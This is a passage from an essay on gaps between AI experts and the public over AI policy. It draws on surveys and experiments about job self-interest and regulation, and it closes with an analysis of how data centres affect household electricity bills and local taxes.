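The surveys are also getting old. The public's mood has barely changed. In June 2026, the Pew Research Center found that 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI and 9% were more excited than concerned. Earlier that year, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 17% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next ten years, the same share Pew had found when it asked about the next twenty years. There seems to be no comparable update for the experts. Stanford's AI Index, an annual review of the field, still relied on the 2024 figures in its 2026 edition, as Rossi notes in *When experts and the public see AI differently*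 (2026). AI systems have become far more capable since 2024, and the experts may have become more or less optimistic.

### Asking both groups about specific policies

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) make a newer comparison in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, using descriptions of actual policies and how the government would pay for them. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 401 members of the public and 38 "superforecasters" (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions). About half of the AI experts worked at AI companies, and the rest were policy specialists. All the questions were about the US economy, but only 35% of the economists were from North America, so Karger and colleagues used weighting to correct for this.

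The table shows the share of each group that would introduce a policy with at most minor changes.

| Policy | Public | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining worth up to $25,000 a year for displaced workers | 78.5% | 71.8% | 69.2% | 76.3% |
| More generous unemployment insurance | 64.0% | 62.3% | 55.8% | 63.2% |
| Tax on heavy users of electricity for AI | 55.2% | 30.5% | 42.3% | 44.7% |
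| Universal basic income of $1,000 a month | 47.9% | 37.4% | 34.6% | 39.5% |
| Guaranteed federal job at $15 an hour or more | 57.1% | 13.7% | 34.6% | 28.9% |

Retraining and better unemployment insurance had majority support in every group. The groups disagreed most about the job guarantee. Most of the public supported it, while 56.8% of economists opposed it outright, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the same study.

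A sixth policy would have spent about $120 billion a year on speeding up AI research and infrastructure, and 45% of the public supported it. That share is surprisingly high, since polls regularly find that most Americans think AI is moving too fast. One explanation is that some people want AI to move more slowly but don't want another country to get ahead.

The public sample was also unusual. Its members were volunteers from an online panel, and the survey took respondents eight hours on average. Karger and colleagues did not weight the public's answers to match the population. The expert samples were small. Even a random sample of 52 people would have a margin of error of about 14 points, so chance could explain the differences between AI experts and economists on most of these policies, but not the 43-point gap between economists and the public on the job guarantee.

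Elected officials are worth comparing with both voters and experts. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 officials of American counties, municipalities and townships in 2022 and a new sample of 504 in 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys. The share of officials who thought the government should regulate AI rose from 56% to 74%. It rose from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats.

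Across the two years combined, 80% of the officials favoured stricter data privacy rules, 76% favoured retraining and 72% favoured rules to ensure that AI systems are safe, robust and fair before and during use. Only 24% thought a universal basic income would benefit the country, and 58% disagreed. The officials seem closer to the economists than to the public on that policy, although the questions differed and the officials answered about three years earlier. More than half also said they did not feel informed enough to make decisions about AI. Members of Congress, who have staff to advise them, might answer differently.

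### Four sources of a gap

Experts and voters may disagree about a policy because they believe different facts, hold different values or have different personal stakes. They may also agree on the problem but prefer different remedies. The reason matters because better information could resolve a disagreement about facts but would not obviously resolve one about values.

Experts and the public disagree about some factual questions, such as whether AI will reduce the number of truck drivers. Experts were almost twice as likely to expect a reduction, perhaps because they knew more about self-driving vehicles. The number of drivers in the 2040s will show who was right. To find out whether different forecasts explain a disagreement over policy, researchers can compare experts and voters who make the same forecast. If these two groups also want the same policy, the different forecasts probably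 explain the disagreement.

Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) came close to this test in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*. In May 2024 they asked 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults when AI systems might have experiences of their own, such as pleasure and pain. Both groups gave 2050 as their median estimate of the year by which this would be as likely as not. Yet 66% of the public thought governments should regulate such systems immediately, compared with 41% of the researchers. Different timelines can't explain that gap, but another factual disagreement might explain some of it, because 59% of the public and 46% of researchers thought that AI systems with experiences would be more dangerous to humanity than those without.

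Values are harder to measure than forecasts. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, found a way to do it. They asked 119 academic AI experts and 1,110 members of the public to judge things that AI might do, such as creating many jobs or deciding legal cases. Each person saw 15 of 71 such scenarios and rated how likely, risky, beneficial and desirable each one was. In simplified form, the relationship between the last three ratings is:

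desirability = b × benefit − r × risk

Here b and r are the weights that people give to benefit and risk. If experts and the public disagree about what AI will do, their ratings of benefit and risk will differ, and if they have different values, their weights will differ. Suppose two people agree about what an AI judge would do, and both give it 5 for benefit and 4 for risk. One weighs benefit and risk equally, so the total is +1 and he wants the AI judge. The other counts risk one and a half times as heavily as benefit, so the total is −1 and he doesn't want it.

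Brauner and colleagues found both kinds of difference. The experts expected lower risks and greater benefits, and gave risk less weight relative to benefit. The method doesn't separate facts from values perfectly, because people who like a technology tend to rate it as both more useful and safer. What looks like a factual judgment about risk may therefore partly be a feeling about AI in general.

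The local officials' views also suggest that values matter. Republican and Democratic officials had similar expectations about most effects of AI, but Democrats wanted more regulation. Republicans expected slightly worse effects on people's quality of life. If policy views depended only on expected harm, Republicans should have wanted at least as much regulation as Democrats.

Personal stakes could explain why voters and experts disagree about policies such as a cap on the computing power that companies may use to train a model. An engineer with shares in an AI company might lose a lot of money from the cap, while a nurse probably would not. Researchers can test for this by comparing experts who profit from AI with similar experts who don't, and workers whose jobs AI threatens with workers whose jobs are secure.

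The job guarantee is the best example of a disagreement about remedies. The public supported it even though they expected a smaller fall in labour force participation than economists did, which suggests that greater fear of job loss doesn't explain their support. In forecasts that Karger and colleagues collected for a scenario of rapid AI progress, the median economist expected 55% of adults to be in the labour force in 2050, down from about 62% now, while the median member of the public expected 58%. The economists also thought the job guarantee would bring more people into the labour force than any of the other five policies would, but only 14% of them supported it.

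The economists must have objected to something other than the programme's effect on employment, such as its cost or the kind of work it would create. The disagreement is about values if the public expected the same side effects and accepted them, but partly about facts if the public didn't expect them. Asking both groups what the programme would cost and what its workers would produce would help show which is true.

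### Caplan's case that voters are wrong

In *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2007), Bryan Caplan argued that when economists and the public disagree about the economy, the public is usually wrong. He used a 1996 survey that asked 1,510 Americans and 250 economists with doctorates the same questions. Asked why the economy was not doing better, the public was much more likely than the economists to blame foreign aid, immigration and technology that displaces workers.

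Economists earn more than most people and have safer jobs, so they might find it easy to welcome competition and new machines. They might also share an ideology that favours free markets. Caplan tested both explanations by controlling for factors including income, job security, party and ideology, and most of the gap between economists' views and the public's remained. Non-economists with more education also tended to think more like economists, and Caplan concluded that the main difference was knowledge.

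The errors matter for elections because they are systematic. Suppose that 90% of voters know nothing about a policy and vote at random, while the other 10% know which side is right and vote for it. The right side wins with 55% of the vote (0.9 × 50 + 10). Now suppose that the uninformed voters share a misconception, so only 40% of them choose the right side. It then loses with 46% (0.9 × 40 + 10). Rational ignorance makes voters unlikely to correct the misconception.

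Caplan called one of these misconceptions "make-work bias", a tendency to value jobs for their own sake and to underrate the benefits of producing the same amount with less labour. For example, farm machinery eliminated most farm jobs, but people became richer. If voters have this bias, they may overestimate the lasting harm from AI and support laws that preserve jobs at everybody's expense.

Caplan's argument is a serious problem for anyone who treats a poll as proof that a policy is good. It is weaker for AI than for trade or immigration. His controls show that income and ideology don't explain why economists think differently from the public, but economists could still share a mistake they learned in graduate school. Caplan can reply that experts are more likely to be right than people who have never studied the subject, and that critics should point to the specific mistake. With AI, critics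 at least have a reason for doubt, because economists learned their optimism from machines that replaced some human tasks and left people plenty of others, and AI may leave fewer.

Many economists seem to take that possibility seriously. In the scenario of rapid progress, economists' forecasts imply that AI would cost about 10 million American jobs by 2050. They gave that scenario a probability of 14% on average. And since the public's forecasts of labour force participation were slightly more optimistic than theirs, it is hard to accuse this particular public of exaggerating the threat to jobs. (The respondents had seen historical data and spent hours on the task, so other members of the public might have been gloomier.)

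The Pew gaps can't support the kind of conclusion Caplan drew from the 1996 survey either, because Pew reported simple percentages for each group. Someone would have to rerun the comparison with controls for income, education, sex, ideology and employment in the AI industry. If the experts were still more optimistic than the public after those controls, Caplan's argument would apply much better to AI.

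### Slovic's case that voters count different things

The psychologist Paul Slovic offered a different explanation for disagreements between experts and the public. *Perception of Risk* (1987) reviewed studies in which people ranked 30 activities and technologies from most to least risky. Members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, put nuclear power first, while a group of risk experts put it twentieth. The experts' rankings closely followed how many people each activity killed in a year.

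Ignorance of the death tolls explained only part of the difference. Lay people estimated that nuclear power killed few people in an average year, but they still thought it was very risky because they were judging more than deaths. People saw more risk in hazards that they dreaded, could not control or thought might cause a catastrophe, and in hazards whose risks and benefits fell on different people. New and poorly understood hazards also tended to seem riskier.

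If one hazard kills 1,000 people every year and another has a one in 1,000 chance each year of killing a million, both cause 1,000 expected deaths a year. Someone who counts only expected deaths should be willing to pay the same amount to prevent either, but most people would not see them as equal. A society can plan for 1,000 deaths a year and compensate the families, but a disaster that kills a million people might also destroy the institutions that would have helped the survivors.

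The worst fears about AI have nearly all the features on Slovic's list. If a company lost control of a powerful system, the harm could be catastrophic and fall on people who had never used the system, agreed to the risk or shared in the profits. A voter may accept an expert's estimate of the probability of harm and still want much stricter safety rules than the expert does. Brauner and colleagues built their study on Slovic's approach, and their public respondents gave more weight to risk than the experts did, as that approach would lead us to expect.

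Slovic's findings explain why voters can differ from experts without being mistaken, but they don't show that every fear is reasonable. People may dread something because a film made it vivid, or call it uncontrollable because they don't know about the controls. Caplan could accept that fairness matters and still point out that voters who care about it can be wrong about the odds. Telling people the facts and asking again would help separate considered objections from misunderstandings. Learning the exact probability of a risk should not remove someone's objection to being exposed to it without their consent.

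### What experts stand to gain

Caplan could test whether economists' incomes shaped their opinions about the economy as a whole. AI experts have a more direct stake in AI policy, because regulation could affect their salaries, shares, research funding and prestige. Three-quarters of the experts Pew surveyed expected to benefit personally from AI.

Experts' trust in AI companies seems to vary with where they work. Among experts at universities, 60% had little or no confidence that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of experts at private companies. General trust doesn't explain the whole gap, since McClain and colleagues found that the two groups had similar views of the government's ability to regulate AI. Company experts may know more about the precautions their employers take. People who already trust AI companies may also be more willing to work for them.

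O'Donovan and colleagues' survey asked whether companies should be allowed to train AI on any publicly available data, a policy with obvious financial consequences for the industry. Tech Brew (2025) reports that 25% of the researchers in industry said yes, compared with 20% of the UK public. Academic researchers were even more likely than the public to say that companies should need explicit permission from the original creators. The five-point gap between industry researchers and the public is smaller than one might expect, given how much AI companies depend on such data.

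Experts who warn about AI can have interests too. A specialist in AI safety is more likely to get funding if people are worried, and an established company might welcome rules that its smaller competitors can't afford to follow. Some public statements are also signed by both academics and AI executives. According to CDO Magazine, the signers of one statement on AI's economic effects included OpenAI's chief financial officer and a co-founder of Anthropic, as well as the Nobel laureates Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and Michael Spence. If a journalist reports only that "experts" signed such a statement, readers won't know that some of them come from AI companies.

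Experts' opinions are still useful evidence, and they are most persuasive when they go against the experts' own interests. Most of the experts Pew surveyed expected to gain from AI, yet most also worried that the government would regulate it too little. Similarly, the AI experts in Karger and colleagues' study favoured a tax on electricity for AI at least as much as the economists did, even though about half of the AI experts worked at companies that might have to pay it.

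### What expertise can settle

Suppose Congress is considering a safety test that would cost developers $10 billion and reduce the chance of an AI disaster by a tenth of a percentage point. The test is worth the money if preventing the disaster is worth more than $10 trillion (10 billion / 0.001). Economists can help estimate the cost, AI researchers can help estimate how many dangerous models the test would catch, and policy specialists can say whether companies would find a way around it.

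Expertise alone can't settle how much the country should pay to avoid a disaster, or whether it matters that the people at risk aren't the ones who profit. Voters can value prevention more than AI researchers do without making a technical mistake, but they are making one if they support the test because they believe it will protect accountants' jobs.

The result of this calculation also depends heavily on estimates that experts dispute. If the test reduced the risk by only a hundredth of a percentage point, preventing the disaster would have to be worth $100 trillion to justify the test. We could not find out which estimate was right by taking a majority vote among AI researchers, but evidence on how well similar tests had worked would help. Where experts have little such evidence, their disagreement is a reason to treat any single forecast with caution, including a reassuring one.

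Researchers sometimes misjudge which questions require technical knowledge. The UCL team found that AI researchers tend to assume people distrust AI because they don't understand it, Communications of the ACM reports. Roshni Modhvadia of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation that studies data and AI, argues that people can form nuanced views of what AI means for society without knowing the technical details. For example, a patient doesn't need to know how a neural network works to decide whether a hospital should tell patients when it uses one.

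Americans seem to want a say without ignoring the experts. When the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) asked them how attention should be divided in policy debates, they gave 57% to science and 42% to public values.

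## How to test for self-interest in jobs

If voters want AI regulated mainly to protect their own jobs, workers whose jobs AI threatens should want regulation more than workers whose jobs are safe. Lundgren and Tallberg found no such difference between broad occupational groups in seven countries. But even if we compared narrower groups and found that translators wanted regulation much more than plumbers, that would not prove that the translators were thinking of their own jobs.

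### Why a correlation proves little

Earlier automation mostly replaced routine work. AI can also do many of the tasks of educated and well-paid workers, and these workers use it most. *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026) surveyed about 25,000 American workers in six waves from December 2024 to March 2026. In the first wave, nearly half of workers with graduate degrees used generative AI at work, compared with about a fifth of those with a high school diploma or some college. These workers probably also differ politically from those who do routine work. *The Electoral Consequences of AI Adoption* (Antoniades, Balcazar and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI-related jobs attract educated workers, who are more likely to lean left.

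Party alone could therefore create a misleading gap in support between exposed workers and others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 75% of Democrats and 55% of Republicans support a safety law, whatever their jobs. If workers in exposed occupations (those with many tasks that AI can do) are 60% Democrats and 40% Republicans, 67% of them support the law (0.6 × 75 + 0.4 × 55). If all other workers are 40% Democrats and 60% Republicans, 63% of them support it. This four-point gap comes entirely from party, since jobs don't affect anyone's view in the example. Education could instead hide self-interest, because educated workers may like AI for its usefulness even if they also want to protect their jobs.

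Researchers can compare workers of the same party, education and income, but they can't match people on traits that nobody measured. In *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, Golin and Rauh (2023) give the example of adaptability. Workers who find it hard to learn new skills might fear automation more and also want a more generous welfare state.

Asking people how threatened they feel has its own problems. Felt risk is only loosely related to exposure. In Hartley and colleagues' survey, respondents in more exposed occupations put their chance of losing their job to AI within two years at 21% on average, compared with 16% among those in less exposed occupations. Felt risk may also partly reflect a general dislike of AI.

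### Separating concern for oneself from concern for others

An experiment gets around these problems by letting chance decide who hears about a threat. Some people read about a threat to their own kind of work, others read about a threat to a different kind, and the rest read a placebo, a text that has nothing to do with threats to jobs. Everyone then answers the same question about AI regulation. In a simple form:

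support = a + b × (news of a job threat) + c × (the threat is to one's own job type)

Each bracket equals 1 if the description fits what the person read and 0 if it doesn't. Average support is a in the placebo group, a + b among people who read about somebody else's kind of work, and a + b + c among people who read about their own. Suppose these averages are 60%, 64% and 69% (invented numbers). Then b, the effect of learning that other people's jobs are at risk, is 4 points, which suggests sociotropic concern. The additional effect when the jobs are like one's own, c, is 5 points, which suggests self-interest.

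Researchers randomly assign the news people read but not their jobs, so both kinds of workers should read both kinds of news. The averages above come from the invented results in this table.

| Support for AI regulation | Placebo | News about routine jobs | News about white-collar jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers in routine jobs | 58% | 66% | 63% |
| White-collar workers | 62% | 65% | 72% |

An analyst who looked only at white-collar workers would put self-interest at seven points (72 − 65). That is two points too high, because the white-collar news was more persuasive even to people it didn't concern. It moved routine workers by five points, while the routine news moved white-collar workers by three. An analyst who looked only at routine workers would put self-interest at three points (66 − 63), which is two points too low. Averaging the two estimates cancels these errors and gives the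 correct figure of five points.

Neither b nor c measures a motive perfectly. A nurse who reads that AI threatens accountants may suspect that nursing comes next, so b can include some self-interest. An accountant who reads the same text may worry more about colleagues than about herself, so c can include some concern for others, though Weeden and Kurzban, with their wider definition, would probably call that self-interest too. Researchers can check by asking people afterwards how likely they think they are to lose their own job. If news about their own occupation increased their support for regulation but didn't make them feel more at risk, self-interest is a poor explanation.

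The test also measures the effect of news about a threat, which differs from the effect of the threat itself. If every accountant already knows that AI can do accounts, another article about it won't change their views, and c will be close to zero even if the threat to their jobs is their main concern. A small c can therefore mean either that self-interest is weak or that people already knew about the threat.

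Small experiments can easily miss an effect. When about half of people support a policy, the difference between two groups of 500 has a margin of error of about six points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of four points, researchers would need about 2,450 people (2 × 0.25 × 2.8² / 0.04²) in each group, and few studies of AI and jobs are that large.

Some experiments vary the threat to jobs but can't separate the two motives. *Public Preferences for Governing AI Technology* (Ehret, 2022) asked 932 people in Germany, the United Kingdom, India, Chile and China in 2019 which of two algorithms the government should prohibit. The algorithms' economic effects influenced people's choices, as did features such as discrimination. But the most severe job risk applied to both the respondent and "others like the respondent", so the experiment varied the two risks together.

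### News about one's own work and other people's

Heinrich and Witko (2025), in *Self-interest and preferences for the regulation of artificial intelligence*, came closest to the test described above. They randomly gave people a placebo, information about how technology would affect routine, repetitive work, or information about how it would affect white-collar, cognitive work. They expected the information about jobs to increase support for regulation, especially when it concerned the reader's own type of job. People responded only modestly on average, but those who knew more about technology responded strongly to the information about AI, as predicted.

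This fits Citrin and Green's argument that self-interest needs a clear link between a policy and one's own situation. A paralegal who knows what a language model can do with a contract will see what the news means for her, but one who has never used a language model may not. However, Heinrich and Witko didn't assign knowledge at random, and people who know about technology may also be better educated or read survey texts more carefully. Researchers could test whether knowledge itself makes the difference by first teaching a random half of respondents how the technology works.

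An average can easily hide a strong response from a minority. If a quarter of people moved by 12 points and nobody else moved at all, the average effect would be three points. Opposite responses can cancel out altogether. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) gave Americans and Germans scientific information about the likely effects of automation on jobs. The information reduced their concerns, but it raised demand for some policies among people with one set of prior beliefs and lowered it among people with another. The same surveys found that a majority saw technology as a major threat to employment overall, while only a quarter were concerned about their own prospects. Worry about overall employment could therefore influence more people's policy views than worry about their own jobs.

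*Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) describes a series of studies that Zhang published in 2022. Information about automation, whether general or about the respondent's own job, changed people's beliefs about the risks but not which policies they wanted, so b and c in the equation were both about zero.

In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in the autumn of 2024. A fictitious politician's warning about jobs increased the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points. They conclude, however, that such warnings did not increase support for policies protecting workers, even among the workers most vulnerable to replacement. This suggests that general concern is easier to arouse than self-interest, although a speech about the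 whole economy gives workers little reason to think about their own jobs.

### When workers learn about their own occupation

In March and April 2022, Golin and Rauh asked 4,284 American workers aged 24 to 54 how likely they were to lose their job, or fail to find one, within ten years because of automation, robots or AI. The average answer was 35%. About half of the workers then saw a figure for their own occupation and how it compared with their guess. The figure was the average answer that workers in that occupation had given to the same question in 2020, not a forecast.

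The effects depended on how far the figure was above or below the worker's guess. For every 100 percentage points above it, support for redistribution rose by 0.22 standard deviations. Golin and Rauh measured this support with an index of views on income tax, a tax on robots, unemployment benefits, early retirement and a universal basic income. Support for retraining programmes and help for the poor also rose by 0.22. Few people saw a figure 100 points away from their guess. For a worker who guessed 20% and saw 45%, support would rise by about 0.055 standard deviations, roughly from the 50th percentile to the 52nd. Seeing any figure at all had a small additional effect. The 0.22 estimate for redistribution is imprecise, with a 95% interval from about 0.01 to 0.43.

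Bad news had more effect than good news. Workers whose occupation's figure was at least 50 points above their guess wanted an average income tax rate four points higher, and said they were about nine points more likely to join or stay in a union. Their intentions to retrain or switch occupation did not change. Good news did not reduce support for redistribution, although very good news did reduce support for the retraining and income programmes.

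This experiment also shows how misleading a correlation might be. Even with controls for occupation, earnings, education and personality, support for redistribution was 0.87 standard deviations higher among workers who were certain they would lose their job than among those who felt no risk, a gap four times the experimental effect. Most of the correlation may therefore have nothing to do with self-interest.

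But workers may not fully believe the figure they are shown. If those who saw a figure 100 points above their guess raised their estimate by only 25 points, the effect of the fear itself would be 0.88 (0.22 / 0.25), about as large as the correlation. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need to ask people for their estimate again after showing them the figure.

In a 2025 experiment, Massimo Anelli of Bocconi University and colleagues gave workers a demonstration instead of a figure. FBK-IRVAPP's *What if you see it?* describes the experiment, which covered 176 occupations in three countries. Each worker saw video evidence that a language model could do the most frequent tasks of their own occupation. According to Battiston and colleagues, the videos affected support for AI regulation and a tax on automation but not for classic redistribution.

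A video of AI doing your daily work is probably the clearest link between the technology and your job that a survey can provide, so the result is some of the better evidence that self-interest affects views on AI regulation. But the experiment, like Golin and Rauh's, showed people their own occupation, and separating c from b requires a comparison group that learns about somebody else's. A translator might want regulation after watching AI translate a contract because she fears for her income, or because she has just learned how capable AI is and worries about everyone.

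### Using AI instead of hearing about it

In July 2023, Haslberger and colleagues gave 1,041 working-age British adults three tasks: improving an email about a workplace dispute, judging which of two texts was more persuasive, and answering questions about a difficult passage. They encouraged 504 of them, chosen at random, to use ChatGPT and told the other 537 to work without it.

Using ChatGPT did not make people feel their jobs were at greater risk. It made them more positive about AI, by five to eight points on questions about its benefits. They also became seven to ten points less likely to see AI as a serious threat to humanity or to want the government to limit some uses of it. Yet they became more supportive of government training programmes and somewhat more supportive of jobs and benefits for the unemployed, and they placed themselves further to the left.

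Haslberger and colleagues concluded that concern for others had outweighed self-interest. On their account, people who had tried ChatGPT expected to do well themselves but realised that others might not, and wanted the government to help. This explanation fits the averages. However, the researchers had preregistered a different prediction, that using AI would make people feel less secure, and they did not directly test whether worry about others caused the change.

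Some of the details also fit poorly with the idea that using AI creates sympathy for people who might lose their jobs. Men's support for unemployment benefits rose by about 0.3 points on a five-point scale, while women's fell by about the same amount, and it is hard to see why using AI would make only men more sympathetic. Men may have been thinking of themselves, since they became, if anything, more worried about losing their job to someone with better technological skills, while women became less worried.

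Hartley and colleagues found that American workers who use AI at work put their chance of losing their job to it within two years at 25%, while other workers put theirs at 18%. For users, ten more hours of use a week was associated with an estimate about three percentage points higher, even among people with similar backgrounds in the same broad occupation.

Both results may be right. Haslberger and colleagues' respondents spent about half an hour on the survey, whereas many of Hartley and colleagues' had used AI for months. How people use AI may also matter. The more fearful users in the American survey were more likely to use it for programming, mathematics and other technical tasks at the core of their jobs, while the less fearful were more likely to use it for writing. A programmer who sees ChatGPT write a program may fear for his job more than a manager who uses it to polish an email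 and still has the rest of her job to do. But the American result is a correlation, and fear could also lead to more use if people who worry about AI practise with it to avoid falling behind.

### Regulation or compensation

These studies disagree less once we separate policies that restrict AI from policies that help people who lose out. Anelli and colleagues found an effect on support for restrictions but not for redistribution. In an earlier Spanish experiment by Gallego and colleagues, which Haslberger and colleagues also describe, information about technological risk similarly increased support for slowing technological change but not for compensation. Golin and Rauh found an effect on support for redistribution, but they didn't ask about AI regulation. The one restriction in their survey was a tax on robots, and the rate people wanted rose by about two points for every 100 points of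 bad news. So Golin and Rauh agree with Anelli and colleagues on the policy both studies cover.

Observational studies find more support for compensation than experiments do. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), a study of how parties in 33 parliaments address AI and work, reviews this research and reports that workers at risk of automation tend to support compensation, but not necessarily social investment such as retraining. Much of that research covers earlier automation, which mainly threatened routine workers. These workers often earn modest wages, so they had more to gain from redistribution than the lawyers and engineers whom AI may threaten.

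Income affects which policies serve a worker's interest. Suppose a programme pays $20,000 to anyone who loses a job to AI, funded by a 2% tax on the wages of everyone who keeps theirs. An engineer who earns $150,000 and has a 10% chance of losing her job can expect $2,000 in benefits (0.1 × 20,000) and $2,700 in taxes (0.9 × 3,000). A call centre worker who earns $35,000 and faces the same risk can expect the same benefits but only $630 in taxes. On average, the programme benefits the call centre worker at the engineer's expense. A rule that kept humans in both jobs might help both of them. An engineer who wants AI regulated but opposes redistribution may therefore be acting entirely in her own interest.

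Money may also be a poor substitute for a job. *What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) reports a survey, supported by Google DeepMind, of 8,234 working-age adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Denmark and India. Most workers said they would leave their job for a guaranteed income equal to their salary, but a fifth said they would stay even if offered 120% of it. That fifth was about the same share among low and high earners. No realistic benefit would compensate people like these for losing their jobs, so a law that prevented the loss would serve them better.

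Jacobs also found that people who thought AI was likely to automate their job would accept less money to leave it. The survey doesn't show whether they had begun to give up on the job, or whether people who were never attached to their job are more pessimistic about its future. The results suggest that a single measure of "job threat" is not enough, because workers who value their job for its purpose, company or status became especially pessimistic about politics when they expected AI to harm their whole industry.

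Professionals whose jobs are at risk could therefore look unconcerned in a poll that asks only about a basic income, and hostile to technology in one that asks only about limits on AI.

### Prices matter as well as jobs

People whose jobs are safe have a financial interest in AI too, because it may make the things they buy cheaper. *Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Globalization* (Magistro, Borwein and colleagues, 2025) reports a conjoint experiment with 6,000 people in the United States and Canada. Respondents judged scenarios in which companies adopted generative AI or moved work abroad, with different effects on jobs and prices. Price changes affected their judgments at least as much as job changes did.

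That could be self-interest, even among workers at risk. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that AI cuts prices by 2% for a household that spends $50,000 a year, saving it $1,000. If AI also creates a 1% chance that the worker in the household loses a job, at a cost of $60,000, the expected loss is $600. The household is better off on average until the chance of losing the job reaches about 1.7%. But lower prices also help the whole country, and people who care about struggling families might weigh prices heavily without thinking of their own shopping. Neither the experiment nor a warning about jobs in general separates self-interest from concern for others.

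Magistro and colleagues' comparison of generative AI with offshoring is more revealing. People, especially American Democrats, generally preferred AI. Losing a job hurts a worker just as much whether the work goes to a computer or to another country, so self-interest in jobs and prices can't easily explain the preference. People seem to care how a job disappears, perhaps because of their views on trade or foreign competition. The preference may have changed since. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll of October 2026, more voters said AI was a threat to American workers than said competition from foreign workers was.

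### What has changed since the early experiments

Golin and Rauh surveyed workers before ChatGPT existed, when many of the people who felt most threatened worked in food service, transport and production. Haslberger and colleagues' respondents used the 2023 version of ChatGPT, and 23% had an account but had never used it before. AI systems can now carry out long tasks, such as programming, with little supervision. We can still learn something about how self-interest works from these early experiments, but we can't use their effect sizes to predict how a programmer would respond today.

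Workers now seem to fear losing their jobs sooner. The 2022 workers put their chance of losing their job to automation within ten years at 35%, or about 4% a year if the risk is constant. In March 2026, Hartley and colleagues' respondents put theirs at 20% within two years, or about 11% a year. The comparison is rough, since the samples differ and people rarely adjust such guesses properly for the length of the period. But the newer question asked only about generative AI, while the older one also covered robots and other automation, which should have made the newer figure lower.

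Large companies including Amazon, Microsoft and IBM have cited AI as a reason for layoffs since 2025, and some studies have found fewer jobs for young and entry-level workers. But Hartley and colleagues found no statistically significant change in job postings or layoffs in the occupations most exposed to AI. Their estimates were precise enough to rule out mass displacement in the period they studied, but not a smaller decline in hiring. Workers have mostly formed their fears without seeing large-scale job losses.

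If self-interest grows stronger as layoffs get closer, an experiment might fail to detect it, because workers who already know about the threat will learn little from another article. Another problem, raised by Antoniades and colleagues, is that asking people to imagine losing their job may not show how they behave when they face the risk. Surveys that follow the same workers as AI reaches their occupation would help with both problems, especially if they record the workers' views before it arrives.

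A newer experiment should at least clarify the choice between regulation and compensation. Bottan and Preuss registered a study of 1,500 Americans for June 2026 (*AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, 2026). Participants watch a video on how technology can replace workers, a video on how it can make them more productive, or an unrelated economics lesson. Bottan and Preuss then separately measure participants' expectations for themselves, support for redistribution and support for AI regulation.

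Their videos are about technology in general, so we will learn more from the study about b than about c. Researchers could make the missing comparison with Anelli and colleagues' videos, by showing some accountants AI doing accounts and others AI translating, and splitting translators the same way. If accountants wanted a licensing law for AI more after the accounting video than after the translation video, and translators did the opposite, that would be strong evidence that people were thinking of their own jobs.

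## How to test for self-interest when the costs are local: data centres

Data centres meet Citrin and Green's conditions for self-interest much better than job loss does. People who live next to a planned site can find out how much land, power and water it will use, and they know who will decide on it. Most of the benefits go elsewhere, because the AI's users and the shareholders who profit from it live all over the world. American towns also voted on dozens of data centre measures in 2026, so we have election results as well as polls.

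### Household bills and local taxes

A new data centre can raise or lower its neighbours' electricity bills. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a utility spends a fixed $100 million a year on power lines and plants, plus 5 cents for each kilowatt-hour (kWh) it generates. If it sells 1 billion kWh a year, it must charge 15 cents per kWh to cover its costs. A data centre that buys another 250 million kWh spreads the fixed costs over more sales, and the price falls to 13 cents. But if the utility has to use more expensive power to meet the new demand, and its average generation cost rises to 8 cents per kWh, the price rises to 16 cents.

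Until recently, the saving on fixed costs seems to have been the larger effect. *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, 2026) estimates that each 10% increase in a state's data centre capacity lowered average household electricity prices by about 0.4%. It puts the total reduction for the average household from 2019 to 2024 at about 6%, which would be $9 off a $150 monthly bill.

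Simply comparing states could mislead, because companies may build where they expect electricity to stay cheap. To avoid this problem, Watten and colleagues used the length of the interstate highways that the government planned for each state in 1947, which helps predict where data centres went. They argue that the highway plans don't otherwise affect electricity prices in states with similar populations and economies. That assumption is open to doubt, since highways also attracted factories, which use a lot of power. Two of the three researchers work at EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute.

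They also warn that limits on supply could reverse the effect. Data centres used about 4.5% of US electricity in 2024 and may use 9% to 17% by 2030. *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (2026) finds that this growth affects household costs more through wholesale prices than through the cost of reinforcing the grid. If tight supply raised prices by 1 cent per kWh, a household that uses 1,000 kWh a month would pay $10 more a month. People who fear higher bills may therefore turn out to be right, even if data centres have not raised bills so far.

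The effect on local taxes depends on the deal each town makes. Suppose a $1 billion data centre would normally owe 1% a year in property tax. In a town of 10,000 people, that is $1,000 per resident a year, but if the council waives 80% of the tax to attract the developer, only $200 is left. Such deals are common enough that some of the 2026 votes were about them. In Perry, Ohio, voters decided whether developers seeking certain tax breaks should first have to give the community a financial guarantee.

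People in a host town have self-interested reasons both to support a data centre and to oppose it. The town gets the tax revenue and the noise, but any change in electricity prices may spread across a whole region.

### The votes of 2026

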